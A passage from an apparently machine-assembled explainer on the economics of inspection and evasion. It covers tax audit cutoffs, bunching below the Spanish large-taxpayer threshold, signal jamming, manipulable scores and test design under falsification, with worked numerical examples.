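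The vendors' behaviour fits this account. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or claimed it was frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all did. But the researchers did not specify these tests of learning in advance, and the vendors still selling after four visits may be the ones who were always best at hiding the fish.

In the simulations, frequent visits do worse only until vendors have learned all they can about hiding. After that, more frequent inspections deter better again. Holding back inspections therefore makes sense mainly in short campaigns against inexperienced evaders. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) suggest that police can also take advantage of slow learning by policing the most productive location intensively before offenders adjust.

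In the long run, the best policy in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model is similar to the one in the ten-mile road example. Unpredictable visits can stop sales in every market if there are enough inspectors. Otherwise, it is better to concentrate inspections on one market and stop sales there.

For the consumer campaign, Sernapesca sent letters to households, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. Even without inspections, the campaign reduced hake sales by about as much as inspections did overall, although its effect on all hake falls just short of conventional statistical significance. In markets that had only the campaign, the shoppers found no hiding or false freezing after it began. A campaign lowers the gain from selling without giving vendors a new reason to hide their sales, which is broadly consistent with Nussim and Tabbach's analysis of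 lawful alternatives. Adding the campaign to inspections did not clearly reduce sales further.

The costs per fish are rough because they rest on uncertain estimates of how far sales fell. Unpredictable visits appear slightly cheaper than the campaign, but the government chose to expand the campaign the following year because it expected vendors to find further ways around inspections, so that the inspections would need constant revision.

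### Keeping the criteria secret

The vendors' claims about frozen fish worked because the vendors had learned what inspectors would let pass. An inspector can try to prevent this by keeping some of the criteria secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier, while the employer does not. If the worker knows how much each task counts, he concentrates on the easier one. If he is unsure which will count for more, and dislikes risk, he has a reason to do some of both.

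For example, suppose a plant manager has 12 hours to divide between treating waste water and filtering smoke. An hour produces one unit of water treatment or half a unit of smoke filtering, but the inspector does not know these rates. If every unit of either earns one point, the manager spends all 12 hours on water and earns 12 points. Suppose the inspector instead tosses a coin after the work is done and gives two points for each unit of one task and none for the other. A manager with logarithmic utility spends six hours on each task, producing six units of water treatment and three of smoke filtering.

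Secrecy works here only because the manager is cautious. A risk-neutral manager would still expect an average of one point per unit and would spend every hour on water.

The inspector's secrecy also makes the cautious manager worse off. She has done both jobs, but a coin toss decides whether she earns 12 points or 6. The average is 9, but she values the gamble at only about 8.5, so the inspector may have to compensate her for the risk to keep her in the business. Ederer and colleagues nevertheless identify circumstances in which secret weights do better than published ones and eliminate the entire loss caused by the worker's private knowledge.

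The manager in this example at least knows what both duties are. If the inspector kept the duties secret too, a party that wanted to comply would have to guess what was required and might waste effort on things that did not matter. Publishing an exact threshold avoids that problem but also lets evaders see how far they can go. Secrecy may not last anyway, because an evader who sees the results of enough inspections can work out the weights, as the fish vendors worked out how inspectors treated ice.

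## Audit cutoffs and bunching just below them

An inspector may do best to publish an exact threshold even if many evaders then evade as much as they can without triggering an inspection. The standard example is a *cutoff rule*, under which a tax authority audits every return that reports less than a certain income and none that reports more. In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) found that random audits never do better than cutoff rules and sometimes do worse.

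### Who tells the truth under a cutoff

Suppose the tax is 30 per cent of reported income and the inspector audits every report below 60. An audit reveals the taxpayer's true income, and anyone who has lied pays the tax due plus a token fine.

| True income | Reported income | Audit | Tax due | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| 60 | 60 | No | 18 | 18 |
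| 80 | 60 | No | 24 | 18 |
| 100 | 60 | No | 30 | 18 |

Taxpayers with incomes below 60 report their true income. Reporting less would save them no tax, because the audit would uncover it, and reporting 60 to avoid the audit would mean paying more tax than they owe. Everyone with more than 60 reports exactly 60, the lowest figure that avoids an audit.

The inspector therefore audits only honest taxpayers and none of those who under-report. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, says the money spent on the audits is wasted in one sense, since they bring in no extra revenue. But without the audits, the taxpayers who now report 60 would report much less.

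The inspector could reduce under-reporting by raising the cutoff, but this would mean auditing more honest people. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an audit costs k = 12. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 would make the 40 per cent of taxpayers above it pay about 0.3 more each, or 0.12 averaged over all taxpayers. It would also add audits for 1 per cent of taxpayers, which cost 0.12 on the same basis. The gain and the cost are equal, so 60 is the best cutoff. In general, the best cutoff R satisfies

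t(1 − H(R)) = k·h(R)

where t is the tax rate, H(R) is the share of taxpayers with incomes below R, and h(R) is the density of taxpayers at R. With the cutoff at 60, the inspector collects 12.6 per taxpayer and spends 7.2 on audits, leaving 5.4. With only a token fine, the inspector would have to audit everyone to make them all honest, which would leave 3.

Heavier fines make it unnecessary to audit every low report. If the fine equals the evaded tax, a risk-neutral taxpayer tells the truth when the chance of an audit is at least half. Auditing a random half of all returns would leave the inspector 9 per taxpayer, while auditing a random half of those below a cutoff of 80, and none above it, would leave 9.6. The cutoff rule does better because the inspector spends nothing on auditing people who report high incomes and have little income left to hide.

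The rule is hard to defend as fair. With a cutoff of 60, someone who earns 60 pays 30 per cent of their income, while someone who earns 100 pays 18 per cent. An inspector who cares about fairness as well as revenue would choose a higher cutoff.

### When the inspector cannot commit

After taxpayers file their returns, the inspector knows that every report below 60 is honest and would rather not pay to audit them. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call such an announced policy an empty threat, because taxpayers will expect the authority to abandon it. In their model the authority decides whom to audit only after seeing the reports, and it maximises revenue net of audit costs.

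Suppose half of all taxpayers earn 20 and owe 6, and half earn 100 and owe 30. A high earner who reports 20 saves 24 if not audited, and pays the missing 24 plus a fine of 24 if audited. An audit costs 12. The authority never audits a high report, and low earners have no reason to lie.

High earners are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the authority audits half of the low reports. The authority is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

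share of low reports that are false = k/(evaded tax + fine)

which is 12/48, or one in four. Out of 100 taxpayers, 50 truthfully report a low income and about 17 do so falsely, so a third of the high earners lie. This is the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game again, with the inspector now able to see a report before deciding.

The authority collects 14 per taxpayer after audit costs. If it could commit to auditing slightly more than half of the low reports, every high earner would report truthfully and the authority would collect almost 15.

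Graetz and colleagues also allow for people who comply out of habit. If half the high earners comply out of habit, the others lie two thirds of the time instead of one third, and the total number of lies and audits stays the same. If fewer than a third of high earners are willing to lie, those who are willing always lie, and the authority never audits because too few low reports are false.

Higher taxes also reduce lying in this model. If the tax on high earners rises from 30 to 36 and the fine still equals the evaded tax, catching a liar brings in 60 instead of 48. Audits are then worthwhile even if only one report in five is false, and the share of high earners who lie falls from a third to a quarter. Wilde pointed out that evasion of US capital gains tax was a serious problem even though the rate was low. He conceded that this was not hard evidence, because capital gains also offered more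 opportunities to evade.

The appropriate model depends on the type of audit. According to Caltech, the US tax authority in the 1980s came closest to commitment when its computers compared returns with employers' wage reports, because everyone knew that a discrepancy would lead to an audit. It chose other returns using a secret score that estimated how much an audit would recover, and this method is closer to the model without commitment.

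### Random audits and rewards for the honest

Reinganum and Wilde showed that cutoffs do better than random audits, but they did not look for the best possible rule. Border and Sobel assumed that the authority can commit to a policy and can choose taxes and fines as well as audits. They found that the chance of an audit should fall gradually as reported income rises, and that people found honest in an audit should receive a rebate.

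In this model, taxes and fines together cannot exceed a taxpayer's income. Suppose the penalty for lying takes everything, the tax is still 30 per cent, and the highest income is 100. A taxpayer with that income who reports r tells the truth if

100q + (1 − q)(0.3r) ≥ 30

where q is the chance of an audit. In this example, an audit rate that deters this taxpayer also deters everyone else.

| Reported income | Audit rate needed |
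|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 80 | 8% |
| 100 | 0 |

The audit rate falls as reported income rises because a higher report leaves less tax to evade. If incomes are spread evenly, the authority can keep everyone honest by auditing about 17 per cent of returns. If it had to audit all returns at the same rate, it would need to audit 30 per cent of them.

Rebates let the authority audit even less. Suppose it refunds all the tax of anyone an audit shows to have truthfully reported 20. To keep their average payment at 6, it raises the tax on unaudited reports of 20 to 7.9. Someone with an income of 100 who reports 20 pays the higher tax if not audited and can never receive the refund, so the audit rate needed to deter this falls from 25.5 to 24 per cent.

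Taken to its limit, this logic produces a strange tax under which people who report 20 would hand over their entire income unless they were audited, and those found honest would receive 92. The authority would need an audit rate of only 12.5 per cent.

Risk-averse taxpayers would suffer badly under such a scheme, but some reward may still be worthwhile. Mookherjee and Png (1989) also arrived at random audits and rewards for honesty when taxpayers are risk-averse. A small reward adds little risk for honest taxpayers, while the higher tax that pays for it makes lying less attractive.

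Border did not expect rebates to become law. He doubted that it would be fair to reward only some honest people, chosen at random, or that legislators would pay people for doing their duty. The theory also calls for rebates only in certain income classes, which depend on how incomes are distributed. In practice, a tax authority does not set tax rates and fines, and audits often fail to establish true income because the tax code is unclear.

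### When evaders choose the worst outcome

If an audit rate leaves people exactly indifferent between honesty and evasion, the inspector has to hope that they choose honesty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes instead that indifferent people choose whatever is worst for the inspector. Its model covers benefits and loans, where people gain by claiming too much. One example is a US benefit limited to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

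An agency commits to an audit rate for each possible claim. Payments and penalties depend only on the claim, so the best lie is worth the same to everyone. People lie if they would receive less by telling the truth, and are otherwise honest. As with the tax cutoff, a threshold separates honest people from liars, but here the liars are below it.

Suppose an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits a share q of high claims, a false high claim is worth 2 − 4q, which equals the honest payment of 1 when q is a quarter. In one example with these payments, the agency's payoff at exactly that rate could be as low as 0.25, because everyone might lie. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the payoff is close to 1.875. No audit rate is best, because the agency can always do slightly better by moving closer to a quarter from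 above without reaching it.

Das and colleagues also let the agency commit to a rule that adjusts audit rates to the mix of claims it receives. This gives the agency no advantage as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. Heavier penalties never hurt the agency, because it can offset them with fewer audits, as in Becker's argument. But the model assumes that audits always expose false claims, so it leaves out the concealment that heavier penalties can encourage.

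### Measuring bunching

If people respond to a threshold as these models predict, too many reports should appear on its safe side and too few on the other. Economists call the excess *bunching*. To measure it, they need to estimate how many reports would have fallen there without the threshold.

They divide reports into narrow bins by size and count the reports in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around the threshold where people may have changed their reports. The curve, continued across the window, estimates what the counts would have been without the threshold. The excess is

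B = sum of (observed count − predicted count)

over the bins on the safe side. Dividing B by the predicted count per bin, and multiplying by the width of a bin, turns it into an average change in reports. For example, if the curve predicts 100 firms in each bin of 10,000 euros and there are 300 extra firms, the average change is 30,000 euros. This average includes firms near the threshold that did not respond.

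The analyst has to choose where the window ends. A common method starts with a narrow window and extends it on the inspected side until the number of missing firms roughly equals the excess. This assumes that firms only changed their reports and that none closed down because of the threshold.

### Spanish firms and the large-taxpayer threshold

In 1995, Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above about 6 million euros. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, and its auditors are better qualified on average. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same taxes and reporting requirements, but those above it are monitored more closely, so firms have a reason to stay just below it.

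In *Under the Radar*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2018, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied 285,570 observations from company accounts for 1995 to 2007, covering firms with revenue between about 3 and 9 million euros. The number of firms rose clearly just below the threshold, and the estimated average reduction in reported revenue was 94,000 euros, or about 1.6 per cent. Other reasonable choices of window and curve gave averages between 89,000 and 108,000 euros.

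Many firms remained just above the threshold, even though reporting slightly less revenue would have spared them closer monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to the costs of hiding revenue and other obstacles. Allowing for these firms, they estimate that the firms that bunched reduced their reported revenue by 276,000 to 520,000 euros. The lower figure implies that about two thirds of firms just above the threshold did not respond. The upper figure comes from the point where the observed counts return to the fitted curve, at 6.53 million euros.

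Bunching was stronger where sales leave a paper trail. In sectors such as metal manufacturing, which sell less than 10 per cent of their output to final consumers, the average response was between 110,000 and 150,000 euros. For retailers, restaurants and hotels, which sell mostly to consumers, it was between 60,000 and 70,000. A business customer has a reason to record its purchases, because it can claim a tax credit for them, and auditors can compare those records with the seller's return. Extra auditors achieve less with a restaurant paid in cash, so the restaurant has less reason to stay below the cutoff. Restaurants may therefore evade more than manufacturers even though they bunch less.

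### False reporting or lower output?

A firm can keep its reported revenue below 6 million euros by hiding sales or by selling less. To tell these apart, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at spending on materials and wages as shares of reported revenue. In their appendix, they derived how each share should change as revenue crosses the threshold from below.

| What bunching firms do | Materials share above the line | Wage share above the line |
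|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide revenue only | Lower | Lower |
| Hide revenue, overstate materials and understate wages | Lower | Higher |
| Observed change | Lower, from almost 80% to 78% | Higher, from 10% to 11% |

Just below the cutoff, reported materials are a higher share of revenue and reported wages are a lower share. If firms cut production to stay below the cutoff, both shares should be lower there, because these firms are more productive than the others just below it and need fewer inputs for the same revenue. Hiding revenue while reporting all inputs should raise both shares. Firms can also overstate materials to reduce corporate tax and value-added tax, and understate wages to reduce payroll tax. Of these three explanations, only the last fits the changes in both shares.

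The result shows that lower output cannot fully explain the bunching, though some firms may still have cut production. Firms with large wage bills might also find it harder to hide revenue, which would leave more of them above the cutoff even if no firm misreported wages. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because bunching is not noticeably weaker in sectors with more employees per firm. But their test compares sectors, so it could miss such a difference between firms in the same sector.

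### What else could produce a bunch

Firms that round their figures create clusters at round numbers whether or not a rule applies there. Rounding could therefore explain some of the bunching at the Spanish threshold, which was originally one billion pesetas (about 6.01 million euros). But rounding should draw firms from both sides into a narrow spike, whereas the excess in Spain began about 300,000 euros below the threshold and the gap was above it. The researchers also excluded firms with unreliable data, often because of rounding. Where rounding is a greater concern, an analyst can measure the clusters at round numbers where no rule applies and subtract a similar amount from the cluster at the threshold.

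A lower corporate income tax rate for small Spanish firms is unlikely to explain the bunching. The revenue limit for this rate coincided with the monitoring threshold only in 2004, yet firms bunched at the monitoring threshold every year and showed no bunching in response to the tax break. A smaller cluster appeared near 4.75 million euros, where firms could become subject to an external audit of their accounts, but it was too far from the monitoring threshold to affect the main estimates.

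Some firms may have stayed below the threshold by splitting in two. The unit counted each legal entity separately, or each group that files tax returns together, so a firm could move some of its sales to a sister company without hiding anything. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite anecdotal evidence of this in Spain. Splitting would count as bunching, but closer audits would not necessarily find unreported revenue.

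Bunching also misses evasion by firms far from the threshold. A firm with revenue of 9 million euros would have to hide a third of it to get below the threshold. Firms well below the threshold already escape the unit, so they can evade without changing their revenue. Average taxable profit was about 5 per cent of revenue below the threshold and 6 per cent above it, and this gap persisted far from the threshold. If closer monitoring caused the gap, most of the evasion it prevents is by firms that never bunch. The size of the bunch therefore shows how strongly firms near the threshold want to avoid the unit, and cannot be used to estimate total evasion.

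In an article for the University of Warwick, Almunia proposed replacing the threshold with enforcement that increases gradually with a firm's size and complexity. As in Border and Sobel's scheme, a small change in a report would then cause only a small change in the chance of detection. Firms would no longer have an obvious level to report just below, though they could still gain a little by reporting less. Economists could no longer use bunching to study how firms respond to enforcement.

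## Signal jamming: manipulation that everyone expects

Even without a threshold, evaders gain from a report that looks better. An inspector who understands this will expect some exaggeration and allow for it, but evaders will exaggerate anyway. Economists use the term *signal jamming* for costly manipulation that the observer expects and discounts.

### Why no one can afford to stop

Suppose each plant reports a cleanliness score, and its licence fee falls by 4 for every point the inspector believes it deserves. The report combines two things that the inspector cannot see separately:

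signal = true conduct + manipulation

Adding m points to the score costs the plant m²/2, so each further point costs more than the last. The plant adds points until the next one would cost more than the 4 it brings, so it stops at 4 points and spends 8.

The inspector can work this out and subtracts 4 from every report. A plant with a true score of 60 reports 64, the inspector concludes that the score is 60, and the plant has spent 8 for nothing. But if the plant stops manipulating, it reports 60 and the inspector concludes 56. The plant then saves 8 but loses 16 on its licence fee. The table compares the plant's payoff with what it would get from an honest report that the inspector believes.

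| | Inspector subtracts 4 | Inspector believes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plant adds 4 points | −8 | 8 |
| Plant adds nothing | −16 | 0 |

In both columns, the plant is 8 better off if it manipulates. It would do better still if it reported honestly and the inspector believed it, but that cannot last, because any plant could then gain by exaggerating. If the stakes double to 8 per point, the plant adds 8 points and spends 32. The inspector's estimate is still exactly right, so an inspector who judged the system by how accurate its estimates were would see nothing wrong.

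Large companies may have a similar problem with internal forecasts. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of Fortune 500 firms in which 80 per cent of respondents thought that investment proposals overstated revenue, and 59 per cent agreed that decision-makers generally adjust forecasts to correct for optimism. The survey does not establish how much of the overstatement is jamming, since 37 per cent thought it was intentional and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. Whatever the cause, decision-makers who mark down every forecast will also mark down accurate ones.

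### Careers and market entry

Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns has the same structure. A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented he is, and employers pay him the output they expect from him. Working harder makes him look more talented, but employers know how hard a manager at that stage of his career will work and subtract that effort, so one who slackens looks less talented than he is.

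Suppose a career lasts four years, the manager does not discount future pay, and a year's luck varies as much as talent does among new managers. One more unit of output in the first year raises pay by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth, or about 1.08 in total. Another unit is worth 0.58 in later pay in the second year, 0.25 in the third and nothing in the last. Effort is efficient when another unit of output costs the manager 1, so he works slightly too hard in the first year and too little afterwards.

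Effort falls because each new result counts for less as the record grows. If talent keeps changing, employers never finish learning about it and effort settles at a steady level. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the 1999 version of the model and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same. The manager's effort produces something, unlike the plant's added points. But the effect of a long record should carry over to inspection, so an evader with no history has the most to gain from manipulating its next report.

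The manipulator can also interfere with what someone else learns about their own prospects. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) describes a new firm that uses its current profit to judge whether to stay in a market. Suppose it expects the established firm to cut prices secretly, lowering the newcomer's profit by 5. If the newcomer earns 2, it concludes that the market would normally bring it 7. Without the price cut, it would have earned 7, inferred 12 and been more likely to stay. The established firm therefore cuts its prices even though the newcomer sees through the tactic. Fudenberg and Tirole contrast this with theories of reputation, in which a firm fights newcomers to signal something about itself, whereas in their model everyone already knows what kind of firm the established one is.

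Subtracting the expected manipulation works in these examples because different truths still lead to different signals. Rasmusen (1997) analyses a case where this can fail. An established firm knows the size of its market, and a possible rival tries to infer it from the firm's profits. The profits may look the same in a large market as in a small one, in which case the rival learns nothing from them. Whether this happens depends on how much a monopoly is worth and how likely a large market is.

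*Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* tested a market-entry game in the laboratory. The established firm could jam the signal by setting a predatory price when demand was high, so that the newcomer made a loss. The study varied how much the future mattered to the players, and established firms jammed more when it mattered more, as the theory predicts. But newcomers made worse inferences than the theory assumes, and sometimes stayed out by mistake when the established firm had not jammed the signal.

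The calculation becomes much harder when several parties keep manipulating each other's signals, because each has to form beliefs about what the others believe. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) solves one class of these games exactly. The solution includes a term for how much each player gains by slightly shifting its opponents' beliefs. In the plant example, the equivalent is the 4 that the plant gains from each point the inspector adds to its estimate.

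### Accurate share prices and wasted investment

Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) applies signal jamming to company earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by selling an asset too early or spending less on looking after customers. Shareholders see the earnings but not how the managers produced them. They expect managers to inflate earnings by a certain amount and subtract it, so the share price is right on average.

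The managers go on borrowing from next year until

next year's earnings lost per unit gained now = [(1 + r)/(1 − s)] × [1 + sw/r]

Here r is the discount rate, s is the share of their stock that managers sell each year, and w is the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. If managers sell no stock, the right-hand side is 1 + r and they invest efficiently. With r = 10 per cent, s = 5 per cent and w = 0.5, it rises to about 1.45. Managers would then reject any hidden investment of this kind that returned less than 45 per cent, even though any return above 10 per cent would benefit the company.

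Stein was responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who had argued that managers who want a high share price have no reason to inflate earnings, because an efficient market will not reward it. In Stein's model the market is efficient, yet managers inflate earnings more when they care more about the current share price.

Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which suggests that investors do not punish long-term spending. Stein replied that jamming would produce the same pattern. If managers accept only projects that return more than 45 per cent, another project is very good news. He thought direct tests would be difficult too, because managers are most likely to cut spending that company accounts do not show separately. Investors can easily see a new factory, so cutting it would not mislead them.

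### When some people manipulate more cheaply

The inspector in the plant example could subtract the right amount because every plant exaggerated equally. Suppose instead that plants differ in *gaming ability*, z, and that adding m points costs m²/(2z). A plant now adds 4z points. If half the plants have z = 0.5 and half have z = 1.5, they add 2 and 6 points respectively, and the average is still 4.

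A report of 66 could now come from a plant with a true score of 64 and little gaming ability, or from one with a true score of 60 and a lot of it. An inspector who subtracts 4 gives both plants 62, so the first loses 2 points because it is worse at gaming, and the second gains 2.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) studied a general version of this problem in *Muddled Information*. In their model, a person's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were judging them, which corresponds here to true conduct. As the stakes rise, observed actions reveal more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

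A linear version makes the loss easy to calculate. Let k now stand for the stakes, and let b be the weight the inspector gives to the signal, meaning the change in its estimate when the report changes by one point. A plant adds kbz points. Suppose that true conduct and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The signal then has a variance of 1 + k²b², of which 1 comes from conduct. The best weight equals conduct's share of the variance, so

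b(1 + k²b²) = 1

At k = 1, b is 0.68, and the signal explains 68 per cent of the variance in true conduct. That share falls to half at k = 2 and to 20 per cent at k = 10. The correlation between signal and conduct falls from 0.83 at k = 1 to 0.45 at k = 10, even though the inspector knows exactly how plants behave and its estimates are correct on average.

An observer who expects manipulation can therefore correct for the average distortion but not for differences between people. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, derives the same condition for a model with several signals. If everyone can distort a signal equally easily, the observer subtracts the distortion and recovers the truth, however high the stakes. If people differ, the observer cannot tell someone with good conduct and little skill at distortion from someone with worse conduct and more skill. These differences do no harm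 if they depend on conduct in a way the observer knows. For example, if cleaner plants also manipulate more easily, their reports still rank the plants correctly, and the inspector can work back to the truth.

This loss can cancel the benefit of a heavier penalty. Suppose a violating plant emits 3 units too much, and the inspector sets its test so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean plants. If differences in manipulation have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the test catches 91 per cent of violators. With constant visits and a penalty of 100, the effective deterrent, (d − a)F, is about 86. If doubling the penalty makes every plant manipulate twice as much, the standard deviation rises to 2 units, the detection rate drops to 44 per cent, and the deterrent falls to about 78. If manipulation less than doubled, the heavier penalty could still deter more, but not twice as much.

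Stakes also rise when more people use the same signal. Frankel and Kartik show in *Muddled Information* that revealing someone's actions to new observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If banks began to set a plant's interest rate by its cleanliness score, and this raised k from 1 to 2, the regulator could explain 50 per cent of true conduct, down from 68 per cent.

### Under-reacting on purpose

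An inspector can reduce manipulation by promising to pay less attention to the signal. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that an observer who can commit to a linear rule should always give the signal less weight than would be best for the data they then receive.

At k = 10, the inspector starts with a weight of 0.20 and explains 20 per cent of the variance. If it commits to 0.19, plants manipulate less and the share rises to 21.7 per cent. The weight is now slightly too low for the improved data, but this lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The gain is larger than the loss because a small departure from the best weight does little harm, while manipulation falls as soon as the weight is lowered.

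The best committed weight solves b(1 + 2k²b²) = 1. In the table, accuracy is the reduction in the inspector's average squared error compared with giving every plant the same score. Without commitment, accuracy equals the explained share.

| Stakes (k) | Weight without commitment | Explained share and accuracy | Weight with commitment | Explained share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.59 | 74% | 71% |
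| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.42 | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.25 | 40% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.16 | 28% | 23% |

At k = 10, commitment raises the explained share from 20 to 28 per cent, but accuracy rises only from 20 to 23 per cent, because the inspector has promised not to use everything it learns. The plants benefit more clearly, since their spending on manipulation falls by about 35 per cent.

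The promise is hard to keep. Once plants have responded to a weight of 0.16, the data support a weight of 0.28, and the inspector would make better decisions that year by switching to it. Plants that expect the switch will go back to manipulating more.

Refitting the rule to new data every year can be worse still, whether the observer is a bank updating its credit score or a developer retraining the grader that scores an AI model. At k = 10, suppose the observer starts by giving the signal full weight. This prompts so much manipulation that the next year's best weight is about 0.01. Hardly anyone bothers to manipulate a signal that counts for so little, so the year after that the best weight is 0.99, and the weight keeps swinging between these extremes. If the observer moved only halfway towards the new estimate each year, the weight would settle at 0.20. At k = 1, the weight settles even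 with full refitting.

Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to other banks, so lenders as a group end up with too much manipulation. A regulator that alone decides how to use a signal doesn't have this problem. Competition can also increase both accuracy and wasted effort. In *Signaling Design* (2025), schools decide how much their grades reveal to employers about students. A monopoly school reveals little, whereas competing schools reveal more to attract able students, who then put more wasteful effort into standing out. The result may reverse if the schools face a binding cap on fees or the students cannot borrow enough.

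An observer that cannot commit to a decision may still be able to limit what it sees. In Ball's model, an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, combines several features of a person into one score for an observer, such as a bank. The intermediary gives some features too little weight, to discourage people from distorting them, and others too much, so that the score is right on average. It reduces the weight on a feature further if people differ more in their ability to distort it. The bank would like to correct the weights, but it cannot work out each feature's contribution from the score alone. Its predictions improve when it relies on such a score, and improve further if it can commit to the decision itself. Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues (2023), in which a decision rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that did not.

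How much commitment helps depends on who manipulates. If the people with the worst conduct are also the most eager manipulators, then at some stakes an observer without commitment does hardly better than a guess, while one with commitment is almost exactly right. Under-reacting is a mistake if the observer mainly wants to know about gaming ability. A college might want to know about it because students who are good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. In the linear model with k = 1, a college that gives gaming ability more than about 38 per cent of the weight in its assessment should react more strongly to the score than it would without commitment.

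### Effort that moves to what counts

In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a job involves several tasks and the employer rewards only the ones it can measure. Workers shift their effort to those tasks, even if they can't manipulate the measurements. Economists call this *multitask distortion*. Aghion and Stein (2008) give the example of a company that can emphasise either growth or profit margins. If stock market investors are watching growth, managers have a reason to pursue real growth at the expense of margins.

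Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to prepare lessons in arithmetic and writing, and pupils' progress in each subject equals the square root of the hours spent on it. Left alone, the teacher spends five hours on each, and total progress is 4.47. If the school then pays a large bonus for arithmetic results, the teacher spends all ten hours on arithmetic. Progress in arithmetic rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but total progress falls by 29 per cent, to 3.16.

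The arithmetic results are correct, so the school has no exaggeration to subtract. A more accurate arithmetic test would not help either. The school could also test writing, or give the two subjects to different teachers. Another option is to drop the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract when an important task is impossible to measure.

The plant manager who spent all 12 hours on waste water, where points were easier to earn, responded in the same way. An inspector who checked that plant's meters for tampering would find nothing.

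### Two kinds of teaching to the test

People use "teaching to the test" for both problems. A teacher who has pupils practise the question format raises their marks without improving their knowledge. This is manipulation, and Frankel and Kartik treat a student's skill in "studying to the test", or access to help with it, as gaming ability. A teacher who drops history to spend more time on tested subjects has falsified nothing, and the pupils do learn more of what is on the test.

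The official results rise in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the two. Two further tests could, one of the same topics in an unfamiliar format and one of topics that the official test leaves out.

| Change in teaching | Official test | Same topics, new format | Untested topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils practise the question format | Up | No change | No change |
| Lessons move to tested topics | Up | Up | Down |
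| All teaching improves | Up | Up | Up |

Results from real schools will be messier, since practising the test format also takes time from other lessons. Nothing important should depend on the extra tests, or teachers will prepare pupils for them too.

The distinction matters when an official chooses a remedy. If every school practises the format equally, the official can subtract the average gain and rank the schools correctly. If some schools practise more than others, the official should give the results less weight or change the format often. Neither correction brings back the history lessons, and making the format impossible to practise could lead to fewer of them, because teaching the tested topics would then be the only way left to raise marks.

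Lowering the stakes reduces both problems but also weakens the incentive to teach the tested topics. For this reason, Lazear accepts some narrowing when he argues for announcing what a test will cover.

### Tests that allow for falsification

Many tests end in a decision to approve or reject. Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design under Falsification* lists drug trials, vehicle emissions tests and bank stress tests among those that people might falsify. An inspector designing such a test cannot simply give the result less weight, because every candidate either passes or fails.

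Suppose a plant deserves approval if its true score is at least 50. Approval is worth 10 to the plant, and each point of falsification costs it 1. If the pass mark is 50, plants with true scores between 40 and 50 can profitably falsify their way to a pass. The inspector can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 60. A plant with a true score below 50 would then have to spend more than 10 to pass, so it does not try. Plants with true scores between 50 and 60 deserve approval but can get it only by falsifying, so they falsify.

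In Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), the inspector's best test also sets a stricter standard than the inspector really requires. It relies on candidates who meet the real requirement to reach that standard through falsification, which separates them from candidates for whom reaching it would not be worthwhile.

The best test also gives some undeserving candidates a chance of approval. Suppose the highest possible score is 57, so the inspector cannot set the pass mark at 60. With a pass mark of 57, plants with true scores between 47 and 50 would falsify and pass. The inspector can discourage them by approving a plant that scores 48 10 per cent of the time, one that scores 49 20 per cent of the time, and one that scores from 50 up to just under 57 30 per cent of the time. A plant with a true score of 49 then gains nothing by spending 8 to reach 57, because the 80-point rise in its percentage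 chance of approval is also worth 8. A plant with a true score of 55 still falsifies, because it spends 2 for a rise worth 7. The inspector wrongly approves about 15 per cent of the plants between 47 and 50 instead of all of them.

Deserving plants bear the cost of this design. One with a true score of 50 spends 7 to prove that it is deserving. An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* notes that the cost of falsification under the inspector's best test may be large. It also considers a test that nobody has reason to falsify, which leaves candidates better off but makes the inspector's decisions less accurate than the best test does.

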